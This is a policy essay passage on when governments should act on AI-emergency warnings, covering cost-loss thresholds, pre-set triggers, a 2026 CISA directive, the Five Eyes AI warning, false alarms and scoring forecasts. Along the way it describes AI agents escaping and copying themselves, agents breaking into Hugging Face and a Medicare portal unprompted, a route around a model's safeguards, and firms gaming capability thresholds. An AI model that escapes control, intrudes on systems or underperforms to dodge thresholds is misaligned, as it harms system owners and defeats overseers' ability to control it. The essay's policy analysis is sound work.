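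The rule gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. Against a loss of $1 trillion, the $50 million restriction is worthwhile at a probability of one in 20,000, and nearly every suspicion in a joint body's files would pass that test. If the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any cost. The restriction may also carry a small risk of catastrophe, for instance if it lets a more careless developer take the lead. The possible loss is then unlimited whether or not the government acts, and the rule can't be used to choose between the two.

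Officials should probably estimate how much each available action lowers the chance of catastrophe, then spend a fixed budget on the actions that lower it most. They could instead put a ceiling on the loss or ignore probabilities below some minimum, but both fixes are arbitrary.

Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because the rule assumes the official decides only once, but she can often start with a smaller step. Suppose a one-day suspension costs $1 million, the company will explain the transfers by tomorrow, and giving an escaped agent another day would add $10 million to the damage. The suspension is then worthwhile if the probability that an agent has escaped is above 10%, even though the full restriction isn't worthwhile until that probability reaches 50%. Because nobody can recall a copied agent, she can act on weaker evidence when ordering a suspension that she can lift the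 next morning. By the same reasoning, she should demand much stronger evidence before making the company permanently delete a model.

One reason leaders wait when the rule calls for action is that they don't bear the loss themselves. One person is clearly responsible for a restriction that proves unnecessary, whereas several people can share the blame for a missed danger. If a minister expects twice as much blame for a needless restriction as for a missed danger, her personal threshold for acting is 67% rather than 50%, so she would not act on an assessment of 55% even if she believed it.

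### Deciding before the warning arrives

A government can reduce this problem by setting the threshold for action before an emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans for particular AI emergencies, with "red-lines" or "triggers" that determine when officials activate them, and regular drills to find faults in the plans. If an alarm turns out to be false, a minister who followed the plan can defend her decision by pointing to it, and if she didn't follow the plan, others can see that too.

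Software repairs provide a working example. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered civilian federal agencies to rank flaws by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do once inside. With this ranking, agencies don't need a meeting to decide whether a flaw is urgent. They have three days to repair some of the worst flaws, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. In certain cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair.

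Other bodies can plan around a rule like this. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that it would make its own new rules on flaws mandatory by 7 December to match the directive.

The directive also has the usual weaknesses of fixed rules. The law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive", because agencies can meet it only if a repair exists and they can apply it to the affected system. CISA therefore lets agencies contact it about special cases, which brings back some case-by-case judgment. A threshold set in advance also has to be enforced to prevent delay. CISA's 2021 directive had deadlines too, but SecurityWeek notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing them.

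Gaming is a bigger worry with AI models. If a restriction applies once a model copies itself in five of ten tests, a company could submit an early version that manages four. An analyst who fears the consequences could stay under a 50% threshold by writing 49% instead of 51%. This is a reason to tie thresholds to things outsiders can check, as CISA's four factors mostly are, and not only to someone's estimate. Thresholds also go out of date. If five successes in ten is alarming this year but ordinary next year, officials will either restrict everything or learn to ignore the rule.

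Case-by-case judgment avoids these problems and can be fast. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly launched its Fable 5 model, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. A list of triggers written in 2025 probably wouldn't have included a ban by nationality. But one fast response doesn't show that officials would act as quickly against a company they liked, or when they were busy with something else.

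A workable compromise is to set a deadline for responding without prescribing the response. If an assessment passes 20%, a named official would have two days to choose an action or explain in writing why she chose none, like the duty to act or explain in European finance. Cheap, reversible steps such as testing could start automatically. Australia's financial regulators already expect something similar of the firms they supervise. Mondaq's *Frontier AI* summarises their message as "Crisis decisions must be made before the crisis", and the regulators want boards to test in advance who may escalate a problem and who may order a shutdown.

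### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Governments have already published at least one shared warning about AI, and its effects can be checked. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies, two of them American, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on behalf of the Five Eyes, the five-country intelligence partnership mentioned earlier. The agency heads expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

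The three-page statement is addressed mainly to company leaders. Its signatories ask them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The signatories acknowledge that these actions aren't new. They give no probability or deadline, and they don't identify any event that would call for a stronger response.

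News reports made the statement's forecast more specific. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* reported that models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses were months away. The Cipher Brief similarly forecast widely available hacking models. Neither forecast appears in the statement, and the statement's own forecast, about exceeding expectations, is almost impossible to judge right or wrong. Three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't clearly confirm the statement's warning, which was largely about malicious people using AI, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

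The most direct follow-up came two days after the warning, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organisations across Canada to patch promptly, collect their logs in one place and separate key systems. The centre said its call followed the joint statement, but its head, Rajiv Gupta, had signed that statement, so the agency was repeating its own advice rather than acting on it as a new decision-maker.

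Other government actions are less clearly linked to the June warning. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security and promised to share more information through Five Eyes channels, and possibly to exchange staff and coordinate tests. Their announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, cites the warning, but the partnership began in 2024 and the announcement also lists several other recent steps. The five countries' security ministers met in August and discussed which characteristics of a model might require extra government scrutiny. That sounds like the start of a threshold, but the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026) doesn't mention the warning.

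Much of the firmer action came before the warning. CISA issued its directive twelve days earlier, and the order against Anthropic's models also preceded the warning. Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* dates the Australian financial regulators' letters to 30 April and 8 May. The regulators then held nine roundtables in June and July with support from the Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber chief had signed the warning, so the warning may have helped there. British financial regulators proposed cyber guidance in November. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) attributes the content of that guidance to lessons from incidents and supervision, and notes that it would add no new rules.

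There is no clear public evidence that the warning caused a binding decision. It may still have had a large effect that went unreported, because a company that replaced an old server in July had no reason to announce why. The agencies could have made the effect visible by asking organisations to repair dangerous flaws within a stated number of days and publishing, six months later, the share that met the deadline.

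An American warning about encryption in December was easier to follow up. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director judged that advances in AI didn't yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to encryption, but urged organisations to adopt standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies publicly backed the request the same day. The government had consulted technology companies beforehand, so this support doesn't prove that the warning changed anyone's mind, but outsiders can later count how many organisations have adopted the standards. The agencies also had good reason to ask early, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read when they can, and a later upgrade won't protect the data they have already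 taken.

### False alarms

A low threshold will produce false alarms. If officials order testing whenever the probability reaches 20%, up to four in five tests may find nothing, and the testing will still have been worth the money. But after repeated tests find nothing, the engineers who run them may doubt that they are worthwhile, and companies may start to answer more slowly.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. The effect may be smaller for AI warnings, because most would go to officials whose job is to read them rather than to the public, but officials also tire of false alarms. From 2002 to 2011, the United States had a colour-coded terrorism scale that never dropped below "elevated", and people mostly stopped noticing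 it. Its replacement used alerts with an end date, which seems sensible for AI warnings too.

The cost-loss rule can take this fatigue into account. If each false alarm also does damage F by making people less responsive to the next one, the threshold becomes (C + F) ÷ (L + F). With F at $3 million, the threshold for further testing rises from 20% to 38%, so the assessment of 23% no longer justifies it. F depends on who sees the false alarm. It is small for a quiet request for a company's logs and large for a televised warning, so officials can tolerate false alarms much more often when they act privately.

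Some warnings look like false alarms because they worked. If the company cancels a stolen password after a warning and nothing happens, outsiders can't tell whether the warning prevented an escape or there was never going to be one. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by checking a fact about the past, such as whether an agent made the transfers, instead of whether disaster followed.

### Keeping score

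In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued some 2,800 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted one | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley predicted none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct |

John Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884 were right 96.6% of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. AI control incidents may be similarly rare among the suspicions that a joint body reviews, so its overall accuracy would reveal almost nothing about how well it identifies real incidents.

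Two more useful measures are the share of real dangers the body caught and the share of its warnings that were real. Finley caught 55% of the tornadoes, and 28% of his warnings came true. With the invented costs above, that record would justify testing after every warning, because 28% is above the 20% threshold for testing, but it would not justify a restriction. Whether a joint body gives too many false alarms therefore depends on how people respond to its warnings.

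Misses are the hardest to count, because nobody knows about them at the time. The body could estimate their number by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the reports it had dismissed. If it had dismissed 5,000 reports, and 2 in a sample of 50 turned out to be real, the best estimate would be 200 misses, though the true number could easily be anywhere from about 25 to 700. Even a rough estimate like this would be better than assuming there were none.

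Probabilities need a different score. The usual one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event and 0 for none. If an agent had escaped, an analyst who wrote 55% would score 0.20 and one who wrote 23% would score 0.59, where lower is better. If no agent had escaped, they would score 0.30 and 0.05. An analyst gets her best expected score by writing the probability she believes, so the method discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution. But when only 2% of suspicions are real, someone who writes 2% every time scores about 0.02, so reviewers should compare the body's score with that baseline.

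An accurate assessment is of little use if it comes too late, so reviewers should also measure the time from the first sign to the first decision. They would have to specify when that period starts. Australia took the Medicare portal offline 89 days after OpenAI's agent got in, but only five days after OpenAI sent its email. A joint body with no power to question companies should be held responsible mainly for those five days, and a government that never gave it that power should be held responsible for some of the earlier delay. The decision also has to deal with the danger. OpenAI's staff shut down a compromised server 40 days after the first sighting of the agents' message board, but the hacking tests were running again two days later.
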